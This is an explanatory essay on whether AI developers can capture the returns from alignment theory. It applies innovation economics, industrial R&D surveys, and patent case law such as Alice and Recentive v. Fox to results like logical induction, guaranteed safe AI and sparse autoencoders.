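# Whether AI developers can capture the returns from alignment theory

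## What appropriability means and what alignment theory produces

Appropriability is the degree to which whoever funds an innovation can keep its returns. Economists use it to explain why private firms pay for some kinds of research and leave others to universities and governments. A drug company that patents a molecule keeps a good part of the returns from it. If one of the company's chemists instead works out a general law about how molecules bind, the company keeps far less, because every other chemist can use the law once it is known.

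Alignment theory is theoretical work on making AI systems pursue intended goals. Universities, non-profit institutes, and the companies that build and sell the systems all do some of it. If those companies can make money from a theoretical safety result, they will fund some of the research for profit. Otherwise, the work depends on philanthropy, public money, or developers willing to fund it at a loss.

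### Why knowledge is hard to own

Knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American public support for computing research, borrows Thomas Jefferson's comparison with a candle, which can light another without burning any dimmer. Nearly all the cost of knowledge comes from discovering it. Later users may have to spend time or money learning it, but they can then use it repeatedly without depleting it.

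The owner of a piece of knowledge also struggles to stop people who haven't paid from using it. When a firm produces a result nobody else can, its rivals learn that a method exists, which the National Research Council considers an important step toward finding that method. Secrecy also makes people trust a result less, because they cannot see how it was produced. This could be a serious problem for safety research, since a developer that wants regulators or customers to believe its model is safe may have to show them how it knows.

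Economists call a good with both properties a public good. Private firms sometimes supply public goods, but markets tend to supply too little of them because much of the benefit spills over to people who did not pay.

Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, treats appropriability as the fraction of an invention's total value that the inventor gets, and notes that even a tiny fraction can be enough to make a profit. Someone who spends $1 million on an idea worth $1 billion to the world profits by keeping anything over 0.1% of that value. So cheap research with a large payoff can be profitable even when appropriability is poor. Winter is more doubtful that this holds for bringing an invention into use, which is expensive. He also warns that an inventor who pursues a bigger share may choose a strategy that shrinks the total.

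### Why firms underinvest in basic research

Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to science in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). He started from the fact that scientific knowledge makes invention cheaper, because an inventor with a good theory wastes less time on dead ends. Nelson's survey *The Economics of Invention* (1959) contrasts Charles Goodyear, who looked for a way to improve rubber by trial and error, with the developers of a new process for sulfuric acid, who could predict most results on paper. But basic research has loose goals, and its results turn out to be useful in fields that nobody had in mind. A firm with a narrow range of products can use only the results that apply to those products, and others benefit from the rest. Long delays and high risk discourage firms further. Nelson's exception was the firm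 with many kinds of products. Du Pont let the chemist Wallace Carothers explore a new class of polymers with no particular product in view, betting that a company that size would find a use for whatever he discovered, and his work led to nylon.

Sixty years later, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, checked the claim about breadth against research spending by French firms between 2000 and 2006. Firms active in more industries did spend a larger share of their research money on basic work. They then fitted a model of the whole economy to the data and estimated that firms don't take into account 68% of the spillovers from basic research across industries, though that figure depends on the model. More surprisingly, firms in the same model do too much applied research, so the shortage is specific to basic research.

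A developer of general-purpose AI is an unusual case by Nelson's measure because it sells one technology to nearly every industry. A discovery about neural networks in general has a decent chance of being useful to it, but a discovery about idealised reasoning is much less likely to be.

Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that information is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it they have no reason to pay. Any buyer can also pass it on at almost no cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. A firm that keeps information in-house can still lose it, because using information reveals part of it and employees change jobs. Research is also risky, and nobody will insure a firm against failing to invent something, because an insured firm would try less hard. These problems are worse for basic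 research, whose output is only an input to more research. If tests show that a metal resists heat, it is hard to charge the manufacturers who use the metal, and nearly impossible to charge a researcher who was inspired to test related metals, or anyone who benefits from what that researcher finds. Arrow concluded that a market economy underinvests in research, and more so the more basic the research is.

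Arrow also showed that perfect ownership of inventions would not fully correct the incentive to invent. Suppose a competitive industry has unit costs of $60 and sells 100 − p units at price p. An inventor with an unbreakable patent cuts the cost to $50, charges a royalty of $10 on each of the 40 units sold, and earns $400. The price stays at $60, so the inventor collects the entire benefit. If the invention instead cuts the cost to $10, the best uniform royalty is $45. The price falls to $55, 45 units sell, and the inventor earns $2,025. Buyers gain another $212.50, which the inventor can't capture by raising the uniform royalty without losing more from reduced sales. Arrow tentatively saw a bias against major inventions here. A monopolist in the same market has an even weaker incentive, because it already makes $400 before inventing anything and would gain only $1,625 from the larger cost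 reduction.

The National Research Council judged that the general presumption of too little research holds even though firms can overspend. Firms can do so when they copy a rival's product with minor changes, crowd into the same promising field, or race to launch a few months early. These cases mostly involve products that are nearly ready to sell, so they don't refute the argument that firms underinvest in theory.

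### Three results from alignment theory

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised reasoning, decision and goal-directedness, meant to inform the design of safe agents. One of its best-known results is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, published in 2016. It addresses how to be sensibly uncertain about mathematics. Real reasoners, human or machine, are constantly uncertain about the logical consequences of what they know. For example, a reasoner might think there is a 10% chance that some very distant digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all of those consequences.

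Garrabrant and colleagues set up an imaginary market. Each logical statement has a share that pays $1 if it is true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. A separate, slow process keeps proving theorems. The traders are efficient (polynomial-time) computer programs that decide what to buy and sell at each set of prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

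The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition. Each day it takes a growing list of traders, caps what each can lose, adds their orders together, and searches for prices at which the combined traders make almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The condition implies that prices settle down over time, that the final prices obey the laws of probability, and that the market comes to price many provable statements near $1 well before their proofs arrive. The algorithm is far too slow to run on anything of interest, and the paper presents it as a theoretical result.

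Formal verification is machine-checked proof that a system meets a precisely stated specification. Engineers already use it on some microchips and critical software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes extending it to AI with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within that world model.

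For an insulin pump run by a neural network, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to doses, meals and exercise. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day stay below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the actual controller meets that bound. The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the world model leaves out a drug that changes how the body handles insulin, the patient is still in danger even though the proof is valid. Nobody knows how to write either the world model or the specification for a general-purpose assistant, so guaranteed safe AI is more a research programme than an established result.

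Interpretability theory includes explanations of how neural networks represent and compute things, and methods based on those explanations for reading a network's internals. Researchers had noticed that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to read neuron by neuron. Nelson Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in space and letting the directions overlap. Overlapping features interfere with each other only when they occur together. If each feature is rare, that seldom happens, and the network benefits from storing the extra features.

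"Toy Models of Superposition" tested this on networks small enough to understand completely. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. It kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but when the features were rare it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

If superposition is right, the features are still present and a suitable method might separate them. One such method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. It turns an activity vector x into a longer list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the trade-off. *Towards Monosemanticity*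 (2023), by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, split a 512-neuron layer of a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside the company, had published much the same method a few weeks earlier. Anthropic had funded much of the theory, but had published it, so anyone could build on it.

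### Codification, distance and who benefits

One way these results differ is in how much of the knowledge is codified, so that a stranger can copy it from the page, and how much is tacit, passing mainly through practice and people. This affects whether a firm could keep the results' value, because tacit knowledge is easier to keep from rivals, at least until they hire the people who have it.

Another factor is distance from a product. Nelson's survey describes a continuous spectrum from basic research to engineering development, along which goals become more definite and outcomes less uncertain. The depth of a piece of work is a poor guide to its place on that spectrum. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson conceded that his early work had partly accepted the conventional picture of basic scientists as uninterested in applications. He changed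 his mind because of the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, so Shockley went back to the physics to understand it. The theory of superposition similarly came after neural networks that puzzled researchers, whereas logical induction had no working device behind it.

The remaining scale measures how much of the benefit goes to the developer that pays for the result, rather than to outsiders such as rival firms, other researchers and the public.

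| Result | Codified or tacit | Distance from a product | Where the benefit falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Codified | Far | Outsiders, so far mainly other theorists |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Framework codified; building world models and specifications partly tacit | Moderate for narrow systems, far for general ones | Both |
| Superposition | Codified | Moderate | Mostly outsiders, as a basis for further research |
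| Sparse autoencoders | Method codified; training and reading them at scale partly tacit | Nearest | Both |

The training objective for sparse autoencoders fits on one line, so a competitor can copy it in an afternoon. Getting good features out of a very large model is harder. Developers have to choose the layer and the value of λ, rescue features that never activate, and judge whether a feature means what it seems to mean. They also need access to the model's internals, which is a complementary asset, meaning something a firm needs besides the idea itself to earn money from it. Logical induction doesn't depend on comparable know-how or access. Everything is in the proofs, so a reader with the right training can understand it as well as its authors do.

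### Commercial advantage and harm avoided

A safety result can give an AI developer a commercial advantage, through a product customers prefer or through cheaper development, and it can prevent harm to other people. Often one result does both. Suppose a sparse autoencoder helps a developer find out why its coding model sometimes writes insecure software, and the developer fixes the problem. Customers get better code and may pay more for it. The people whose data would have leaked from the customers' systems also benefit, but they never bought anything from the developer and will probably never know they benefited.

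Stronger ownership helps a developer capture only the commercial value. Even the inventor with the perfect patent in Arrow's model gets paid through the price of a product, and someone spared a data breach is not a buyer in that market. Commercial value and avoided harm can also conflict. If rivals adopt the fix, the developer loses its advantage, but more harm is avoided because more models write secure code. A developer that keeps the fix secret gets a larger share of a smaller total, which is the problem Winter described.

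The best evidence on how firms capture returns comes from two surveys of American research managers, run from Yale in 1983 and Carnegie Mellon in 1994. Both covered only commercial advantage, so a mechanism that managers rated highly may protect the sales and cost savings from a safety result without compensating the developer for the harm the result prevents.

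## What the Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys measured and found

Economists often study innovation by counting patents or adding up research budgets. These figures are easy to find, but they show little about how a firm makes money from its discoveries. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked the people who ran industrial research about this in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. The team worked mostly at Yale and included Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter.

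The surveys had separate questions about product and process innovations. A product innovation is a new or better thing that a firm sells. A process innovation is a new or better way of making things inside the firm, such as a catalyst that lets a chemical plant run at a lower temperature. The difference matters for alignment theory because AI developers sell model access rather than theorems.

### How the two teams asked

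The Yale survey of 1983 received answers from 650 research managers in 130 lines of manufacturing business, a response rate of 41.6%. The team asked each manager what was typical in an industry, thinking that managers would cooperate more readily if they didn't have to reveal their own firm's practices. All the firms were publicly traded, so the sample had few small start-ups.

Managers rated how effectively six methods protect the competitive advantage from an innovation, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The methods were patents to stop copying, patents to earn royalties, secrecy, sales or service efforts, lead time, and moving quickly down the learning curve. Lead time is the period in which an innovator uses a result before rivals can match it. A firm moves down the learning curve when practice improves its work or lowers its costs.

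Eleven years later, Carnegie Mellon sent a successor survey to 3,240 manufacturing laboratories and got 1,478 replies. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports the results. It leaves out the smallest firms and bases its averages on 1,118 answers about products and 1,087 about processes. This time managers answered for their own firm. For each mechanism, they estimated the share of their innovations over the previous three years for which it had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage. They chose from five bands, from under 10% to over 90%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. The survey also dropped the learning curve from the list of mechanisms and added manufacturing capabilities and "other legal mechanisms", such as copyright.

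| Mechanism | Yale, processes (1–7) | Yale, products (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon, processes | Carnegie Mellon, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents (Yale: to prevent duplication) | 3.52 | 4.33 | 23.3% | 34.8% |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 | not asked | not asked |
| Other legal mechanisms | not asked | not asked | 15.4% | 20.7% |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 | 38.4% | 52.8% |
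| Learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 | not asked | not asked |
| Sales or service | 4.55 | 5.59 | 30.7% | 42.7% |
| Manufacturing capabilities | not asked | not asked | 43.0% | 45.6% |

### Which mechanisms managers rated highly

A Yale score of 5 and a Carnegie Mellon share of 50% measure different things, so only the surveys' rankings can be compared. In both, patents ranked below secrecy, lead time and sales efforts for protecting processes, mostly because rivals can legally invent around them. In the Yale survey, drugs were the only heavily sampled industry in which most managers rated product patents above every alternative. Even drug companies rated secrecy above patents for processes, considering secrecy effective for 68% of process innovations and patents for 36% in the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey.

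Computer makers are the industry most similar to AI developers in either survey. In the Yale survey, they rated patents 3.3 for processes and 3.4 for products. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, they rated lead time highest for products by a wide margin, at 61%. For processes, they rated secrecy (43%) slightly above lead time (40%), though only 20 laboratories answered.

Secrecy suits processes because outsiders seldom see them. A firm wants customers to handle its new product and hear about its advantages, and a rival can buy one and take it apart, but nobody outside the firm needs to see the factory. This also makes process patents harder to enforce, since a patent holder can't easily find out whether a rival is using the method. One chemical company researcher told Cohen and colleagues that for a process that was hard to police, "we'll take a second look before patenting."

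Returns from processes also seem harder to keep overall. In 34 of the 130 Yale industries, managers rated no mechanism above 5 for processes, compared with 11 industries for products. The Carnegie Mellon shares, added up across all six mechanisms, are lower for processes (about 201%) than for products (about 248%). The totals exceed 100% because firms protect the same innovation in more than one way, for instance by keeping it secret until launch and then relying on a head start.

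To find out which mechanisms go together, Cohen and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying patterns behind answers that rise and fall together. They found three groups:

- lead time together with sales, service and manufacturing capabilities, which accounted for about 30% of the variation between industries;
- patents and other legal mechanisms, about 16%;
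- secrecy, about 11%.

The first group fits David Teece's argument that an innovation is worth most to a firm with the right capabilities around it. Patents stayed separate from these capabilities however the researchers analysed the data, and the Yale team had found much the same split. Secrecy was less clearly a group of its own. When the researchers analysed individual respondents instead of industries, lead time on processes was partly grouped with secrecy. For processes, the Yale team also found that secrecy, lead time and the learning curve were linked. This makes sense, because a firm with a better process stays ahead partly by keeping it secret.

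### The rise of secrecy

The ranking of secrecy changed the most between the surveys. To compare the two, Cohen and colleagues dropped firms with sales under $500 million from their own sample and matched 33 industries that both surveys covered. They then ranked the mechanisms within each industry. The table shows in how many industries each mechanism ranked first or second.

| Mechanism | Products, 1983 | Products, 1994 | Processes, 1983 | Processes, 1994 |
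|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0 | 24 | 12 | 31 |
| Lead time | 28 | 18 | 31 | 10 |
| Patents | 7 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Sales and service | 32 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Manufacturing capabilities | not asked | 6 | not asked | 22 |

The number of industries in which lead time ranked first for protecting processes fell from 31 to 10, but this drop is probably less dramatic than it looks. Managers in 1994 could also choose manufacturing capabilities, which ranked first in 22 industries, and some of them would presumably have chosen lead time without that option. Secrecy, however, rose despite the added option.

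Cohen and colleagues didn't know what had caused the rise, but they had some reason to think it was real. In a 1995 National Science Foundation pilot survey that used a rating scale like Yale's, 236 firms also rated secrecy just behind lead time and well ahead of patents. Japanese managers who answered the same questions as the Americans rated secrecy the least effective of the main mechanisms, so the wording alone doesn't seem to explain the high American ratings. One possible cause of the rise is tougher competition. A firm that wants more protection can tighten secrecy more cheaply and quickly than it can build a factory or lengthen its lead.

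### How rivals learn and how fast they copy

The Yale team also asked how firms learn about a rival's technology. For processes, managers gave the highest score to independent research (4.76), in which a firm works out the technology for itself, followed by licensing (4.58). Publications and technical meetings scored 4.07, the same as taking the product apart, and hiring the rival's researchers scored 4.02. Reading patents (3.88) and talking to the rival's employees (3.64) came last. The scores for products were almost identical, except for taking the product apart, which scored 4.83.

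One manager explained that independent research on what a competitor had done often helped his firm's own programme in other areas, so it was less wasteful than it sounds.

A group of 43 industries differed from these averages in that people were their main channel for learning about processes. Managers there rated hiring 5.1, conversations 4.8, and publications and meetings 4.6. AI research probably belongs with this group, since its researchers publish, attend the same conferences and move between employers. If so, secrets should leak faster in AI than the averages suggest.

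Levin and colleagues then asked how long a capable rival would need to copy an innovation well enough to have a real effect on the market, and how much copying would cost relative to the innovator's research. The table shows the number of industries at each median answer for processes.

| Process innovation | Copied within a year | One to three years | Longer, or not in time | Copying costs at most 75% of the original research |
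|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 74 of 129 | 47 | 8 | 109 of 127 |
| Typical, patented | 40 of 129 | 73 | 16 | 78 of 127 |
| Major, unpatented | 22 of 129 | 84 | 23 | 70 of 127 |
| Major, patented | 4 of 129 | 72 | 53 | 25 of 127 |

Copying was rarely free, even for a typical process without a patent. In 58 of the 127 industries, the median estimate was that copying such a process would cost between 51% and 75% of what it had cost the innovator. Few firms were able to copy. The most common estimate was that three to five rivals could copy a major process and six to ten could copy a typical one. These findings qualify Arrow's point that information passes on at almost no cost, since a firm that wants to use a result often has to repeat much of the work.

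The time it took to copy an innovation had little to do with how well lead time worked. Where the correlation was statistically significant, it was below 0.15. A short lead can apparently be worth a lot if the innovator uses it to win customers or gain experience.

### How far to trust the ratings

Evans (2013), in *An Introduction to Levin, Klevorick, Nelson, and Winter (1987)*, thought the Yale study became a classic because the Yale team asked simple questions of people who knew the answers. He also listed the standard objections, which are that people don't always answer accurately, that they use scales differently, and that answers varied enormously within the same industry. Industries were also hard to define. One manager asked whether the team meant large, medium or small air compressors, since he considered the technologies fundamentally different. The team invited him to note where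 his answers differed by size, but he returned the questionnaire with no notes.

Zvi Griliches, an economist who commented on the paper by Levin and colleagues when it came out, wasn't sure that a rating of 5 meant the same thing to different managers. He reanalysed the data and found that industries differed clearly in how they rated patents but hardly at all in how they rated secrecy, the learning curve or sales efforts. He considered this a weakness of the survey, because questions that get similar answers everywhere can't be used to identify what is special about an industry. The same finding is mildly reassuring for AI, which nobody surveyed, because if very different industries rate secrecy about the same, the average is a reasonable first guess for AI too. The average for patents is a poor guess. But the secrecy answers may be mostly noise, and Griliches's test can't rule that out.

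The Carnegie Mellon team used percentages to give the answers a firmer meaning, with mixed success. In *Measuring Appropriability in Research and Development with Item Response Models*, Johnson, Cohen and Junker (1999) compared the share of innovations that respondents said patents had protected with the share they said their firm had tried to patent. A patent can't protect an innovation that nobody tried to patent, so the first share should never exceed the second, but for some respondents it did. They may have treated the five bands as a loose scale from low to high, or they may have thought only of the innovations for which they had used the mechanism. In the second case, 50.6% for secrecy means that secrecy works about half the time when firms try it on a process, not that it protects half of all processes.

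Even taken literally, the percentages count innovations without weighting them by value. Cohen and colleagues gave the example of a firm whose patents protect only 10% of its innovations, but those innovations account for 90% of the value. A mechanism with a low percentage can therefore still matter a great deal. This is a serious problem for AI safety research, where one method that lets a developer release a model it would otherwise have held back could be worth more than everything else its safety team does.

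The ratings also gave only partial support to the idea that firms do more research when they can keep more of the returns. In the first analysis of the Yale data, industries whose best method of protecting returns was more effective introduced new products and processes faster, but their ability to keep returns didn't by itself explain how much they spent on research. Levin and colleagues suggested that good protection encourages spending on original work but discourages spending on imitation, so the two effects could cancel out. A later analysis of individual business units found that measures of the ability to keep returns helped explain research spending, as did technological opportunity and demand.

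### Later surveys that include software

Both surveys covered only manufacturing, and an AI developer has more in common with a software company. Software entrepreneurs took part in the Berkeley Patent Survey of 2008. York University's *High Technology Entrepreneurs and the Patent System* summarises the answers of 1,332 American start-ups in biotechnology, medical devices, computer hardware, software and internet services. The roughly 700 software entrepreneurs rated patents the least important of seven ways to gain a competitive advantage, according to Communications of the ACM. Two-thirds of them neither had patents nor were seeking any. Across all the fields together, the York summary shows that start-ups rated being first to market most important. Only biotechnology firms put patents first, with being first to market close behind.

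Levine and Sichelman (2018) used the Berkeley data in *Why Do Startups Use Trade Secrets?* because they could find no earlier empirical study of trade secrecy that focused on start-ups.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, surveys American businesses that do or fund research, and its figures include larger companies. Its *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* gives the shares of companies that called each kind of protection "very important" in 2022. An AI developer could plausibly fall under any of the first three categories below.

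| Type of company | Trade secrets | Utility patents | Copyrights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | 45.0% | 16.2% | 43.8% |
| Data processing and hosting | 47.8% | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| Scientific research and development services | 55.6% | 46.6% | 18.9% |
| All companies that do or fund research | 45.5% | 28.1% | 26.1% |

In every row, a larger share of companies called trade secrets very important than said so of utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers how an invention works. The gap is narrowest for research services, a category that includes biotechnology companies. The ratings also vary with company size. Among companies with at least 25,000 employees, 58.3% called utility patents very important and 66.7% said the same of trade secrets, so a large AI developer may care more about patents than the software average implies.

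Whether secrecy has kept growing in importance since 1994 is less clear. In 2018, NCSES found that 51.7% of research companies called trade secrets very important. That share had fallen by 2022, but so had the share for patents.

NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry* counts the companies that use each method, so it doesn't depend on a rating scale. It covers American companies of every kind in 2021, most of which do no research. About 13.9% had nondisclosure agreements or noncompete clauses, 7.3% had trade secrets, and 1.6% had utility patents.

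Patents therefore rank low in software too, even more so than in manufacturing. Secrecy still ranks above patents, and start-ups still value being first. The federal figures don't show whether secrecy ranks above lead time, because the survey covers only intellectual property. They also don't separate products from processes, so the two manufacturing surveys remain the best evidence on processes.

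### Is alignment theory a process innovation?

Neither team asked about theorems, so the surveys apply to alignment theory only by analogy. The closest match is process innovation, because a developer doesn't sell its understanding of superposition but may use it while building and checking a model.

The developer that used a sparse autoencoder to find out why its coding model wrote insecure software has the same two reasons to prefer secrecy to patents as a manufacturer protecting a factory process. Its customers can't tell from the improved code how it fixed the problem, much as someone holding a plastic bottle can't tell which catalyst the factory used. And if the developer had patented the method, it would struggle to discover whether a rival had used it in training.

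The analogy is weaker for formal verification, because the value of a machine-checked proof lies partly in letting other people check it. A hospital that buys insulin pumps, or the regulator that approves them, would want to see the specification and the world model along with the proof, which makes the proof part of the product. The Carnegie Mellon averages suggest that secrecy is about as effective for products as for processes, and that the other methods of protection are all more effective for products, with lead time rising from 38.4% for processes to 52.8% for products. Treating verification as a process could therefore make it look less profitable than it is. But a manufacturer that has to disclose its proof can't keep it secret, so the average for secrecy wouldn't apply to it.

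Agent foundations resembles the surveyed innovations least. The Carnegie Mellon managers were thinking of innovations that gave their firm an advantage over competitors. Logical induction has given no developer an advantage, so keeping it secret would have protected nothing. It is an input to further research, like the basic science in Nelson's account, and the surveys had no category for that. A theorem may become a process innovation when someone builds it into a training method, but by then it will probably have been public for years, and the developer can protect only its own work on the application.

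The surveys asked about firms' own innovations, which a firm can choose to keep secret, but universities and non-profits produce much of alignment theory and publish it. Anthropic couldn't have kept sparse autoencoders to itself, for example, because Cunningham and colleagues had already published much the same method. In the Yale survey, independent research was the best way to learn about a rival's process, and it works even better when the independent researchers don't want to keep their results secret.

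The analogy therefore works well for interpretability methods that a developer uses on its own models, and best for the know-how around them. It is about half right for formal verification. We can learn little from it about agent foundations until someone finds a use for the theory.

### What the analogy predicts

If alignment theory behaves like process innovation, developers should earn very little from patents on it. The use of process patents to earn royalties had the lowest effectiveness score in the Yale table, at 3.31. Substantial licensing income would count against this prediction, but many patent filings wouldn't refute it, because Cohen and colleagues found that firms also patent to block rivals and to have something to trade in negotiations.

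Secrecy should be the most effective way for developers to capture returns from their research, and it should protect know-how better than theory. One would expect developers to publish general explanations of how networks store features but withhold their training recipes and the details of their work on their newest models. If a developer publishes these too, either secrecy doesn't work in this field or the developer wants something other than sales from the research.

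Lead time should usually last months rather than years. In 1983, respondents in most industries thought rivals could copy a typical unpatented process within a year, and a method published with a paper and working code should take less time to copy. A lead of a few months could still be profitable if the developer uses the method to improve a model while customers are choosing it. But lead time on processes seems to depend partly on secrecy, so a developer that publishes a method immediately probably gives up most of its lead.

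For theory that is already public, complementary assets should matter most. The Carnegie Mellon managers ranked manufacturing capabilities second for processes, well above sales and service. An AI developer's nearest equivalents are its trained models, computing power and training staff. Developers with the largest models should therefore profit from alignment theory no matter who publishes it, and a small institute with better theorems but no model should earn almost nothing from them.

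## Patents, copyright and licensing

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of filing. In exchange, the owner has to publish how the invention works. The managers in the Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys considered patents a weak way to protect a process, even though they had in mind things like catalysts and machine tools, which, unlike theorems, the law allows a firm to patent.

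### What a patent needs

An American patent ends with a list of claims, each a single sentence that marks out what the owner controls. A claim has to meet four requirements, which lawyers know by their section numbers in the patent statute:

- It covers an eligible kind of thing (section 101). Processes and machines qualify, but courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas.
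- It is new (section 102).
- It would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field (section 103).
- The patent describes it well enough for such a person to make and use it (section 112).

Logical induction would probably have met the last three requirements in 2016, but it fails the first, eligibility. The Supreme Court set the current test for eligibility in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a case about using a computer as a trusted middleman in financial trades. A court first asks whether the claim is directed to something excluded, such as an abstract idea. If so, it looks in the rest of the claim for an "inventive concept" beyond the idea itself. Running the idea on an ordinary computer doesn't count. A claim to "assigning probabilities to logical statements by finding prices that no efficient trader can exploit" is abstract at the first step, and adding "on a computer" doesn't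 supply an inventive concept at the second.

An older case, *Parker v. Flook* (1978), involved an invention closer to a safety monitor, a method for updating the alarm limits on a chemical process. The inventor's formula set each new baseline to a weighted average of the old baseline and the current reading, and put the alarm limit a fixed margin above it. The Court found nothing inventive apart from the formula and refused the patent. Three years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr*, it allowed a claim that used a well-known equation to recalculate the curing time of rubber and open the mould at the right moment. An alignment team that claims a statistic and an alarm is therefore in a weaker position than one that claims a whole process in which the statistic changes how a model trains or what it can output.

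The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods only "as such", and a claim that involves a computer easily avoids this exclusion. The test for obviousness is harder to pass, because examiners ignore any feature that doesn't help solve a technical problem. Under the European Patent Office's guidelines, using a neural network in a heart monitor to spot irregular heartbeats counts as technical, but sorting documents by their text alone does not. A verified controller for an insulin pump resembles the heart monitor, but a sparse autoencoder that finds a language model's features for legal text is close to document sorting, so it may be harder to patent.

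Researchers can also lose patent rights by publishing before they file. American law gives inventors a year after their own publication to file, while Europe has no general grace period. The RSA encryption method, for example, relies on an eighteenth-century theorem that nobody could own, but its inventors got an American patent for using the theorem to encrypt messages. They had let a magazine describe the method before they filed, so they couldn't get patents in most other countries. Alignment researchers who post their papers online before filing give up the same foreign rights.

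### Recentive v. Fox

Recentive Analytics sells software that schedules live events and decides which television programmes to show in which cities. It sued Fox for infringing four patents. Some covered a process that collects data about events, repeatedly trains a machine-learning model on the data, produces a schedule, and updates the schedule when the data change. The others covered a similar method for television.

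On 18 April 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all American patent appeals, upheld a lower court's ruling that all four of Recentive's patents were ineligible. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, a law firm's commentary, says this was the first time the court had applied the *Alice* test to machine-learning patents. Recentive had argued that repeated training and real-time updating made its methods inventive. Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Circuit Machine Learning Patents Ineligible in Recentive Analytics Inc. v. Fox* explains that the judges replied that all machine learning works this way. Crouch (2025), in *“Do it on AI” Claims Are Abstract Ideas*, noted that the court took some care to limit its holding. The court ruled out patents that only apply generic machine learning to new kinds of data, but left room for patents that disclose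 an improvement to the models themselves.

Recentive's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, argues that the judges reduced the claims to a few generic steps and never analysed the television patents separately. It warns that a smart watch with a seizure-detecting algorithm would be ineligible unless its inventor had also improved the underlying model. It also quotes IBM as saying that uncertainty over eligibility would make the company rely more on trade secrets and copyright. These are the losing side's arguments, but the warning about secrecy fits what managers told both survey teams.

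The petition does not support patents on theorists' work, because it accepts that mathematical algorithms like the one in Flook are properly excluded. It objects that the Federal Circuit has stopped asking whether a patent would tie up a basic tool of science, as a patent on logical induction would.

The Supreme Court denied the petition on 8 December 2025, according to the case's docket, *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (2025). The denial leaves the Federal Circuit's ruling in force without deciding whether it was correct. The legal news service MLex reported that other defendants soon began to cite the ruling and that at least two federal judges asked for arguments about it. MLex suspected that the ruling would have a broader effect than the Federal Circuit had intended.

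Whether interpretability work can be patented depends largely on what is new about it. A developer that trains a standard sparse autoencoder on its latest model has applied a known technique to new data, which is roughly what Recentive did. The developer has a much stronger case for a patent if it invents a training objective that makes models work better.

### Ex parte Desjardins

Google DeepMind's patent application, whose first-named inventor is the researcher Guillaume Desjardins, describes one such objective. It deals with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses its ability to do one task when it learns a second. The claimed method trains a model on one task, measures how important each parameter is to that task, and then trains the model on another task while protecting the important parameters.

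Desjardins and his colleagues published a version of the method in 2017 as elastic weight consolidation. When the network learns the second task, training minimises

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L₂ is the error on the second task, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the first task, Fᵢ estimates how much the first task depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Moving a parameter by 1 from θᵢ* adds a penalty of 5λ if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.05λ if Fᵢ is 0.1. The network therefore learns the second task mostly by changing parameters that matter little to the first. A developer might use the same penalty to stop later training from weakening a model's safety training, although DeepMind designed it for learning in general.

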